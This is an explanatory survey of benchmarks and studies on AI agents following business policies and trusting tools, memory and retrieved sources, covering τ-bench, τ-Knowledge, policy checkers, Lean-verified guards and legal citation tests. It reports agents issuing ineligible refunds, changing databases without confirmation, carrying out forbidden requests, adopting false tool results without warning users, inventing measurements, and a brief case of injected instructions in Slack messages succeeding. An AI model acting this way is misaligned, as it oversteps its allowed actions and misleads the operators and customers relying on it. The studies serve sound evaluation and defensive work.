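τ-bench, the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has the policy in its context, along with tools that read or change a database of orders or reservations. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.

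Software then compares the final database with the only state that fits both the policy and the customer's wishes. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as the amount of a refund. The task counts as a success only if both checks pass.

This scoring is quick and objective, but it can miss violations. An agent that returns the right item without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy and still passes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that 52 of one agent's 239 successful retail conversations contained a violation.

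In 2024 Yao and colleagues tested how much GPT-4o used the written policy by removing it. GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could solve. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its success rate fell from 33% to 11%. GPT-3.5's rate on the airline tasks fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that it had hardly been using the policy.

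About a quarter of GPT-4o's failures on retail tasks came from misapplying the rules. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The store permits only one exchange per order, so the agent should have exchanged both items together. GPT-4o exchanged one item first and could no longer exchange the other.

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the early failures. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Sierra corrected many tasks in 2026, when it released τ³-bench.

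*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom test in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through part of the work. Agents did much worse at this than when they controlled everything themselves. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, frontier models now routinely solve more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single attempt. In spring 2026, voice agents solved only 26–38% of tasks on calls with realistic noise and interruptions. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and longer tasks, which need an average of 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in the original.

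### A refund the agent should refuse

Suppose a customer booked two economy seats five days ago and bought travel insurance. A friend has postponed the wedding she was flying to, so she wants to cancel and get her money back. The customer is invented, but the rules come from τ-bench's airline policy:

$$\text{may cancel}=\text{unflown}\land\big(\text{booked within 24 h}\lor\text{airline cancelled}\lor\text{business class}\lor(\text{insured}\land\text{reason covered})\big)$$

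In words, the passengers must not have flown any part of the trip yet, and at least one of the four conditions in the large brackets must hold. The insurance covers only health and weather reasons. That limit is in the policy's booking section, while the other conditions are in the cancellation section.

The agent opens the reservation and finds the right section. The trip is unflown, the booking is more than 24 hours old, the airline hasn't cancelled, and the seats are in economy. But the customer has insurance, so the agent concludes that it can refund her and calls `cancel_reservation`. The tool cancels the trip without checking eligibility. The agent could cite the correct paragraph, but it never checked whether a postponed wedding is a covered reason. The reservation should have stayed as it was, so the agent fails the task.

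An agent that gets this right may still give in later. The customer might say she is a gold member. Membership does not affect cancellations but does affect compensation for delayed flights, so an agent that confuses the two sections could treat it as a reason for an exception. She might also say that she now feels ill. The policy does not cover customers who change their reason, and the agent has no tool for checking her health.

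Stronger models make similar mistakes. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 160 agent actions, with the preceding conversations and only the relevant clauses, and asked whether each action complied. In four cases it misclassified a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour window.

### When the agent has to find the policy

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the agent search for its rules. Its test, τ-Banking, has 97 customer-service tasks at an invented bank with 698 documents. On average, a task requires information from 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use 51 others only after finding them in the documents. If it misses the page on replacing a lost card, for example, it may not learn that there is a tool for ordering a new card.

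The table shows the percentage of tasks that models completed on a single attempt. The middle column gives results when the researchers put all the necessary documents in the context. The last column gives each model's best result from four search methods.

| Model | Documents supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7 | 24.7 |
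| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3 | 20.6 |

Every model did better when given the documents, but even the best one still failed 60% of the tasks. Perfect search would therefore not have prevented most of the failures. The tasks are difficult partly because they are long. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each of 9.5 steps right 91% of the time completes about 40% of tasks.

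Agents also made mistakes in applying the rules. The bank rejects any request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute pending. When a customer asked to open a dispute and raise her credit limit, many agents handled the requests in the order they came and didn't notice the conflict. In another task, a customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes. Many agents paid her the credits even though they had already seen that one dispute was still under review.

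Putting all 698 documents in the context worked worse than searching, with a success rate of about 12% at best. With no documents, the average success rate was about 2%.

Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark launched in March 2026, when the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 25.5%. Its pass^4, the chance of completing a task on all four of four attempts, was 9.3%. Two months later, Sierra reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. GPT-5.5 could choose between several search methods, which may account for some of the gain. By December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, both within a point of it. The best agents still fail almost half of these tasks on a single attempt.

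### Rules in the context

In all these tests the agent reads its policy at run time. A new rule takes effect as soon as somebody edits the document, but the model has to process the text again in every conversation. Running GPT-4o on the retail tasks cost Yao and colleagues $0.38 per task, and 96% of that paid for input, mainly the policy and the tool descriptions.

An operator can also give the policy to a separate model that checks the agent's work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models for this kind of job. Each takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about how the policy applies, and labels the text, for example as breaking a forum's rules or not. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model.

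Analytics Vidhya's *What is gpt-oss-safeguard?* (2025) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, both gpt-oss-safeguard models applied several policies at once more accurately than GPT-5's reasoning version. They also beat the gpt-oss models they were trained from. The further training did not change their size, so this is evidence that training can improve rule-following without adding parameters. However, the tests covered labelling content, not making decisions about refunds.

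The larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, and fits on one H100 graphics card, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The extra reasoning takes time, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for cases where accurate labels with an explanation matter more than speed.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. Before each action that would change the database, a second model reads the policy and the whole conversation, then either allows the action or blocks it and names the missing step. It caught most violations while blocking about half as many actions as checkers that see only the tool call. In the refund example, a checker that reads the conversation could see that the customer's reason was a postponed wedding, but it could also misjudge the rule, as Sonnet 4.5 did with the 24-hour window. Yu and colleagues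 built their own version, which made conversations take 74% longer on average.

### Rules in the weights

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in December 2024, trains a model to remember written rules and reason about them. A model first answers prompts with the relevant safety rules in its context, and a second model grades the answers using the same rules. The developers train the model on the best answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to recall them. Reinforcement learning then rewards further answers that follow the rules. Because people don't have to write the example answers, developers can easily produce a lot of training data.

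StrongREJECT and XSTest are two common tests of the method that xinli95 describes in *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*. StrongREJECT measures whether a model resists attempts to trick it into helping with something harmful, and XSTest measures whether it still answers harmless questions that look dangerous. The OpenAI researchers reported improvements in both respects, so the model hadn't just become more likely to refuse. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models.

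These results concern a small number of general safety rules that one developer applies to all its users. They don't show how well a model would remember an airline's baggage allowances. Most of the extra work happens during training, and the prompt no longer needs to contain the rules. But changing a rule requires retraining, as with the hepatitis threshold, so the method is a poor fit for a company that revises its refund policy every few months.

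The gpt-oss-safeguard models combine the two approaches. Training makes them better at applying policies in general, while the policy itself stays in the context, where the operator can edit it.

### Rules in program code

A program can check each tool call before it runs, as in Nowaczyk's design. Writing such checks by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the policy. For each rule, the model picked the tools to block and a condition from a fixed list that people had already programmed, such as "the ticket is in basic economy". The team ran the extraction five times and kept the rules that came up in most runs.

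More than a third of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones were unusable as extracted. For instance, the retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that look the customer up, so no conversation could have started. Another program detects such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools.

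Yu and colleagues tested the checks with Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and reran the airline tasks with the older, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They counted violations with separate, hand-written rules. The table gives percentages except in the column for database changes.

| Test | Checks in code | Database changes | Changes that broke a rule | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
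|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma | no | 353 | 66.3 | 39.2 | 32.4 |
| Airline, Gemma | yes | 116 | 2.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Retail, Gemma | no | 611 | 30.8 | 52.4 | 41.0 |
| Retail, Gemma | yes | 582 | 6.9 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
| Airline, Llama | no | 413 | 86.9 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| Airline, Llama | yes | 28 | 7.1 | 46.8 | 46.8 |

The checks prevented most violations in every test. On the airline tasks they also made Gemma more consistent, raising its pass^4 from 21% to 34%. The most common violation was changing the database without the customer's confirmation, but how often this happened depends on whether a single "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together. If it can, Gemma's airline violation rate without the checks is 37% rather than 66%. A programmer writing the check has to choose one reading of the policy, although a language model can leave the ambiguity unresolved.

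Llama's success rate doubled, but this is weak evidence of its skill as an airline agent. With the checks on, it passed 117 of 250 conversations while changing the database only 28 times. In at least 89 of the conversations it passed, it correctly changed nothing. Many airline tasks, like the wedding refund, test whether the agent refuses, so a program that blocks most actions can raise the score considerably.

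*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses checks written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proves that the checking program never lets through a call that breaks the formal rules. Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes on the airline, retail and telecom tasks without the checks, and none with them. Task success fell from 72.7% without the checks to 68.9% when a blocked agent learned only that its call had failed, and to 70.9% when the program also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

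The proof covers only the formal rules, which leave out parts of the written policy. A language model that judged the conversations against the full policy still found violations in 6.5% of them with the checks, compared with 9.7% without. Yu and colleagues' hand-written airline rules also don't test whether the insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling, so the wedding refund would have counted as compliant. A program can read the booking date and cabin from the database, but the reason appears only in the conversation. Turning it into a value such as "health" or "change of plan" would usually take a language model.

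Each check takes microseconds and needs no call to a model. The drawbacks are maintenance and blocked work. If a new rule uses a condition that isn't on Yu and colleagues' list, somebody has to program that condition. Sankar and colleagues needed 583 lines of hand-reviewed Lean for three policies.

Strict rules also stop legitimate actions. In a simulated Slack workspace, Yu and colleagues tightened a rule so that the agent could write only to recipients the user had named. Attacks hidden in messages, which had succeeded in 15 of 105 attempts, then failed every time. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57% to 14%, because many tasks involved people or channels it had to find by reading.

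### Larger and newer models

The table compares Sankar and colleagues' results without the checks by model size. All the models are from the Qwen3.5 family except the largest, which is from the later Qwen3.8 release. The last column comes from a separate test in which users directly asked the agent to do something forbidden. All figures are percentages.

| Parameters | Tasks completed | Conversations with a violation | Forbidden requests carried out |
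|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
| 2 billion | 68.3 | 15.4 | 53.1 |
| 4 billion | 83.8 | 7.6 | 71.6 |
| 9 billion | 84.9 | 5.1 | 74.4 |
| 27 billion (newer) | 77.7 | 6.6 | 40.3 |

Going from 2 to 4 billion parameters halved the share of conversations with a violation, and further increases made little difference. The 27-billion-parameter model also judged the conversations, including its own, so the small differences between the three largest models may not mean much.

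Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models carried out more of the forbidden requests, likely in part because they were better at using the tools. Their success on ordinary tasks in the same test rose from 20% to 67% as size increased. But the newest model completed more of the ordinary tasks than any other (75%) and fewer of the forbidden ones. Its training probably explains this better than its size does.

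The banking results also show no consistent benefit from size. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the smaller Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro with and without the right documents. Reasoning made a bigger difference. GPT-5.2 completed twice as many tasks with high reasoning as with none, although its weights were the same.

Newer models have improved most clearly at repeating their successes. GPT-5.2's pass^4 on the banking tasks was 36% of its single-attempt score, and GPT-5.5's was 55%. Sierra found that GPT-5.5 also made about half as many searches per task, with more precise queries, and searched again when the conversation changed direction. When a customer grew more frustrated, for example, it looked up the procedure for transferring her to a human, while weaker models kept to their original plan.

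## When does looking things up make answers worse?

Most of the lookup failures so far came from searches that missed the right document or from agents that misapplied a rule. An agent can also find a document, follow it exactly and give a wrong answer because the document is wrong.

### False results from a working tool

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with tools that returned false results. For web search, the study used 418 factual questions and had another model insert a false answer into the text of the search results. An agent that searched for the German chancellor might find the answer given as Olaf Scholz (who had already left office), an invented politician named Teslan Fengrave, or "11".

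Two other tools also returned errors. One was a second language model that summarised documents for the agent, and the researchers replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one. The other ran code for arithmetic problems, and software changed every number the code printed.

The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent, for plausible errors such as naming the former chancellor. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

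| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by another model | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Running code | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The last column matters most, because an agent is supposed to rely on search for questions it can't answer on its own. Some of the switching there is reasonable, since a model whose training data ended a year ago should accept a search result that names a new chancellor. But the switching rate also stayed above half for facts that never change. All 14 models first answered correctly that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false results. Agents even adopted answers like "11" in 12.6% of cases.

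Larger models usually adopted fewer errors, but not with every tool. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 repeated 22.5% of the false summaries, compared with 61.4% for the 12-billion version, but the two were almost equal with code. OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model adopted slightly more false calculations than its 20-billion one. On some of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false answers, and did so in 33–40% of cases where they had the right one beforehand.

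The models often detected that something was wrong. When the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 adopted a false calculation, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false result included a warning to the user. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers appeared as ordinary text from the user. The models could evidently do the sums, so they seem to have relied too much on the tool.

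Instructions helped a little. Telling these six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with no real loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the search figure further, to 67.6%, but they also rejected some correct results, and their accuracy when the tools were right fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

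Yang and colleagues also labelled the search results, and models adopted 74.9% of false answers labelled as highly reliable and 70.3% of those labelled as unreliable. The source made little difference either, with models adopting 72.2% of false answers attributed to the news agency Reuters and 71.1% of those attributed to the social network X. Further training of three open models reduced adoption by at most 4.7 points, and some training methods increased it.

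### Old notes with new dates

A source can also be out of date. Agents that work with the same person for months store notes, such as the person's usual airline or meeting room, which may later stop being true. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when an old note contradicts a current source. In one of their 150 scenarios, the calendar puts a meeting in Room B and a stored note puts it in Room A. The right action is always to follow the current source, here the calendar.

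The models tested were four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The second column of the table shows how often each model followed the old note when the note was plain, and the third shows how often it did so when several changes, including a later date, made the note look current. The last three columns give the percentage of correct actions in a separate comparison.

| Parameters | Followed plain old note | Followed current-looking note | Correct, no labels | Correct, with source and date labels | Correct, old note removed |
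|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19 | 63 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 billion | 0 | 72 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 billion | 0 | 93 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 100 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

Larger models were less likely to be misled by the plain note but more likely to be misled by the disguised one. The date was the main reason the disguised note misled the two larger models, and a date one day later than the calendar entry was enough to mislead them. Further tests showed that the larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why false dates misled them more. It is a little harsh to call this a failure of judgement, because if a colleague's note is newer than the calendar entry, the meeting may really have moved.

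Hospitals could easily create the same problem by accident. If someone uploads a 2015 guideline again in 2026, the file may be dated 2026, and an agent that prefers recent documents would then choose it over the current one.

The experiment can't show that even larger models would do worse, because its largest model is tiny by current standards and the four models differ in training as well as size. In a similar test with Llama models, the effect of a newer date was small at 1 billion parameters, largest at 3 billion and somewhat smaller at 8 billion, so the effect doesn't simply grow with size. The models also read the calendar entry as fixed text and couldn't check it again. The search results of Yang and colleagues suggest that much larger models are still vulnerable to plausible errors, but not that they are more vulnerable than small ones.

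A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it made the models follow the old note more often. Marking the calendar entry itself as authoritative reduced the larger models' reliance on the old note by 42 and 33 percentage points, but barely changed the two smallest models. Only removing the old note worked at every model size, so operators have good reason to delete superseded guidelines instead of leaving the agent to choose between versions.

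### Whom to believe in a disagreement

Deleting old documents doesn't help if the current one contains a typing error. The agent then faces a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between what it learned in training and what the source says. It will repeat the source's errors if it always defers to the source, but it will miss updates such as the new hepatitis threshold if it always trusts its training.

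In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models follow a wrong document and how often they ignore a correct one, using 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses. They asked each question without a document, then with a correct document, then with versions that contained a wrong answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the correct one. It answered 45 mg when the document was changed to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document was changed to 300 mg.

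GPT-4o therefore rejected an absurd dose but accepted a believable one. Across all the questions, it adopted the document's error in 60.8% of the cases where it had known the right answer, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. Both models kept their own wrong answer over a correct document in only about 4% of cases.

These rates don't by themselves show that GPT-4o deferred too much. When only the document was right, GPT-4o gave the right answer 90.3% of the time, and when only its memory was right, 32.7% of the time. Let *w* be the share of such disagreements in which the document is wrong. A model that always follows the document is right in 1 − *w* of them, so GPT-4o's own judgement is better only if

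$$0.903\,(1-w)+0.327\,w>1-w$$

This holds when *w* is above 23%. GPT-4o would have done better by always copying a well-kept set of guidelines, which is wrong in perhaps one disagreement in twenty. Using its own judgement might have been worthwhile with the open web.

The team also tried a correction that needs no training. It compares the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with and without the document, adjusts for the fact that answers with a document nearly always look more certain, and keeps the answer with the higher score. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% of all cases to 10.7%, while errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. These figures give equal weight to cases with a right and a wrong document. At the same error rates for each kind of case, the correction would no longer improve accuracy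 if fewer than about a quarter of disagreements came from a wrong document.

When a model's memory and its tools disagree, how often the tool-based answer is wrong depends heavily on how well the model uses its tools. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had seven models answer mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions twice, once only from memory and once only with tools. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three ways of settling disagreements between the two answers, calculated from their counts. The last column assumes that the model always picks the right answer if it has one.

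| Model | Answers disagreed | Always follow the tool | Always follow memory | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 82.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 26.7 | 54.5 | 60.1 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 39.1 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 11.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |

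GPT-4o should usually have followed the tool, but the three smallest models would have done much better ignoring it. A calculator rarely makes mistakes, so most of the smaller models' errors with tools probably came from choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong inputs. The paper treats 70 billion parameters as a threshold for fewer conflicts, but the seven models differ in too many other ways to establish a size threshold.

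Even if GPT-4o had chosen perfectly between its own answer and the tool's, its accuracy would have been less than 3 points higher than if it had always followed the tool. For Qwen2.5, the gain would have been almost 12 points, because often only one of the two answers was right.

Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreements. A prompt that warned of misinformation lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 14.1% to 13.8%, while retrieving additional text lowered it to 11.5%. Retrieval lowered Qwen2.5's rate more, from 26.9% to 17.9%. A model and its tool can also give the same wrong answer, so fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean more right answers.

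### Training a model to resist bad advice

A clinical guideline also gives step-by-step instructions, and a sound procedure can be wrong for a particular patient. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to good and bad procedures. Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM 5.2 attempted problems in mathematics, programming, web search and office work. For each problem, another model wrote a useful plan and a plausible but misleading one, and a separate checker made sure that neither gave away the answer.

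Misleading plans lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 2.3 and 43.3 points. Gemini's mathematics score fell the most, from 76.7% to 33.3%. Useful plans raised the score in 8 of the 12, most of all in office work, where GLM rose from 45.6% to 62.4%. Some plans began well and then turned bad. In 10 of the 12, models did worse with these than with plans that stopped after the good steps, so a reliable start didn't help them spot the later errors.

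Misleading plans hurt larger models more on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They lowered the scores of Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters by 5.6, 9.8 and 11.4 points. The two larger models started from higher scores, but they also lost a larger share of them, about 40% compared with 27% for the smallest.

The team then trained two open models to rely on plans more selectively. In the first stage, each model saw a task with a misleading plan and learned to produce a solution known to be correct. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving tasks despite such plans. Useful plans appeared only in the final test. The table gives the scores in percent.

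| Task and training | No plan | Useful plan | Misleading plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, untrained | 66.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| Mathematics, first stage | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics, both stages | 73.3 | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| Shopping, untrained | 25.2 | 35.6 | 15.4 |
| Shopping, first stage | 30.8 | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| Shopping, both stages | 32.0 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

After the first stage, the model had mostly learned to ignore plans. Misleading plans did far less damage, but useful ones helped little, and in mathematics the model did slightly worse with a useful plan than with none. The second stage restored the benefit of useful plans in mathematics but made the model more vulnerable to misleading ones again. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

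The shopping results are more encouraging. The trained model lost less than one point with useful plans and doubled its score with misleading ones. Training on a mixture of good and bad plans might preserve more of the benefit of good plans, since Wang and colleagues never showed the models that a plan could be worth following. A model trained to distrust instructions is a poor choice for a hospital whose guidelines are nearly all right.

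### Irrelevant passages

A source can be accurate and current but still not help answer the question. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine each stage of retrieval for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. For each question, the software retrieved 16 passages from sources that included research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B answered with and without these passages.

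Only 22% of the passages supported any point that a correct answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. The long exam questions had the worst results, probably because their many patient details misdirected the search.

The models also cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o received about 3.5 relevant passages per question and cited 1.8 of them, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages. With retrieval, the share of answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Llama also left out more of the essential points when it used retrieval.

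GPT-4o had more correct answers to lose than Llama, so its larger drop doesn't mean that irrelevant text confuses stronger models more. Its individual statements also stayed more accurate. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were correct, and this fell to 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figure fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. Llama also cited many references that the search had never returned, and the experts could not confirm the existence of 77% of these, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

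Kim and colleagues then added two steps to the search. A small model, trained on the experts' judgements, removed irrelevant passages, and the software searched again using the answering model's first response as the query. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, plain retrieval raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% to at most 62.0%, and the improved version raised it to 64.8%. On the harder MedXpertQA, the improved version raised Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to 21.8% and GPT-4o's by 6.6 points.

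On three easier tests, where GPT-4o already scored between 86% and 93%, the improvements did not clearly raise scores. The condition for useful lookup predicts this result when closed-book accuracy is high. Both models are old, and an agent that writes its own queries would probably search better. The study's main lesson for current systems is that an evaluator should check the retrieved passages as well as the final answers.

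Useful text can get buried in an agent's own records in the same way. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the relevant conversations in an agent's memory and added as many as 400 irrelevant ones. An answer counted only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory at most twice. With the HippoRAG memory system, the scores of three Qwen3 models fell by 16 to 20 points as the number of irrelevant conversations grew.

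With another system, LiCoMemory, the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models stayed at about 80% throughout. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 53% from the start, largely because it searched too often. Larger models therefore scored higher with LiCoMemory but could not make up for the other system's weakness.

### Unneeded calls and missing ones

The simplest way to avoid a bad result is not to ask for one. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define tool overuse as calling a tool for a question that the model can answer without it. If a model can answer a share α of all questions unaided, and calls a tool on a share β of those, then

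$$\text{overuse rate}=\alpha\,\beta$$

A model that can solve 80% of a set of problems without a calculator, but uses one on 70% of those, has an overuse rate of 56%. Llama-3.1 8B had a rate above 50% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Some of these tool calls only wasted time, but others made the answer worse. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 73.0% without tools. With tools available, it made 2.55 calls per problem and scored 54.5%. The stronger GPT-4o made only 0.27 calls per problem and scored about 79% with or without tools. Tools did help on questions about recent facts, where they raised GPT-4o's score from 47% to 65%.

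Qian and colleagues trained open models on worked examples that mixed steps a model could do itself with steps that needed a tool, and that explained why each step did or didn't use one. After training, Mistral 7B made 0.60 tool calls per mathematics problem, down from 3.90, and its accuracy rose from 13.25% to 22.75%. On recent facts, it averaged exactly one search per question and scored 64%, almost the same as GPT-4o. But Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model lost 6 points in mathematics after the same training.

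Agents also fail to make tool calls they need. Another part of the test gave the agent vague requests, each missing two to four details, and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-4o asked 1.17 questions on average and recovered 41% of the most important missing details, while the trained Mistral 7B asked 3.6 and recovered 74%. The researchers suspect that large models are overconfident about what users want. In the tramadol question, an agent that doesn't ask about kidney function may never search for the rule that applies.

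Sometimes an agent needs information for a tool call and no available tool can supply it. The agent should then say so, but a model may guess and make the call anyway. In the oncology study, for example, Llama-3 measured tumours at positions it had invented. A checker that only looks at the format of a call can't catch this, because an invented position has the same format as a real one.

### Citations that don't support the claim

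Checking the sources exposes such errors only if the citations are accurate, and about a quarter of the oncology agent's were not. Inaccurate citations have had the most attention in law, where a court can punish a lawyer for a false one.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research products that combine a language model with a legal database. The vendors had advertised these products as a solution to invented cases, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The Stanford-led team wrote more than 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

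By that definition, the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two products. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

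In one example from outside the main test, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws from a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search by similarity can return a decision that a later court has overturned or that applies only in another state, just as it can return an outdated guideline.

The three products date from the first half of 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* says the study did not cover their successors, LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief can't show how common such errors are, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast.

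Court records suggest what kinds of errors occur, but not how often. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of them from 2026. In 933 of the listed matters, someone had cited a real source for a claim it did not support. A program that only checks whether a case exists would miss those errors.

Demir's own experiment tested whether models decline to answer when the right source is missing. Each question quoted a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five listed rulings it was citing, with "none of these" as a sixth option. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case. Six general language models still chose a listed ruling instead of "none of these" in 38% to 86% of those questions, depending on the model. They were mostly small, cheap models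 on low reasoning settings, so the best current models might do better.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong ruling in 30.1% of the altered questions, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious general model. But Jev also chose "none of these" for 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct answer, while Gemini did so for fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini on this test, using Jev would avoid about 130 wrong citations but lead a lawyer to look up at least 660 more questions unnecessarily. Counting only these two kinds of error, Jev is the better choice if a wrong citation is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary lookup, which is probably true for a court filing.

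Cross-checking halved the number of wrong citations when Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Adding a decision model costs little. One matched Gemini's accuracy on the unaltered questions at about 1/55 of the cost.

Checking a finished document is harder, because the checker has to find and read the source. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

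Models find it especially hard to catch citations that are correctly formatted but don't support their claims. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports recall of only 37% to 61% on the hardest examples. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, so checking a long brief would take hundreds of steps. Some court opinions are available only in commercial databases, so people without a subscription, and any agents they use, are at a disadvantage.
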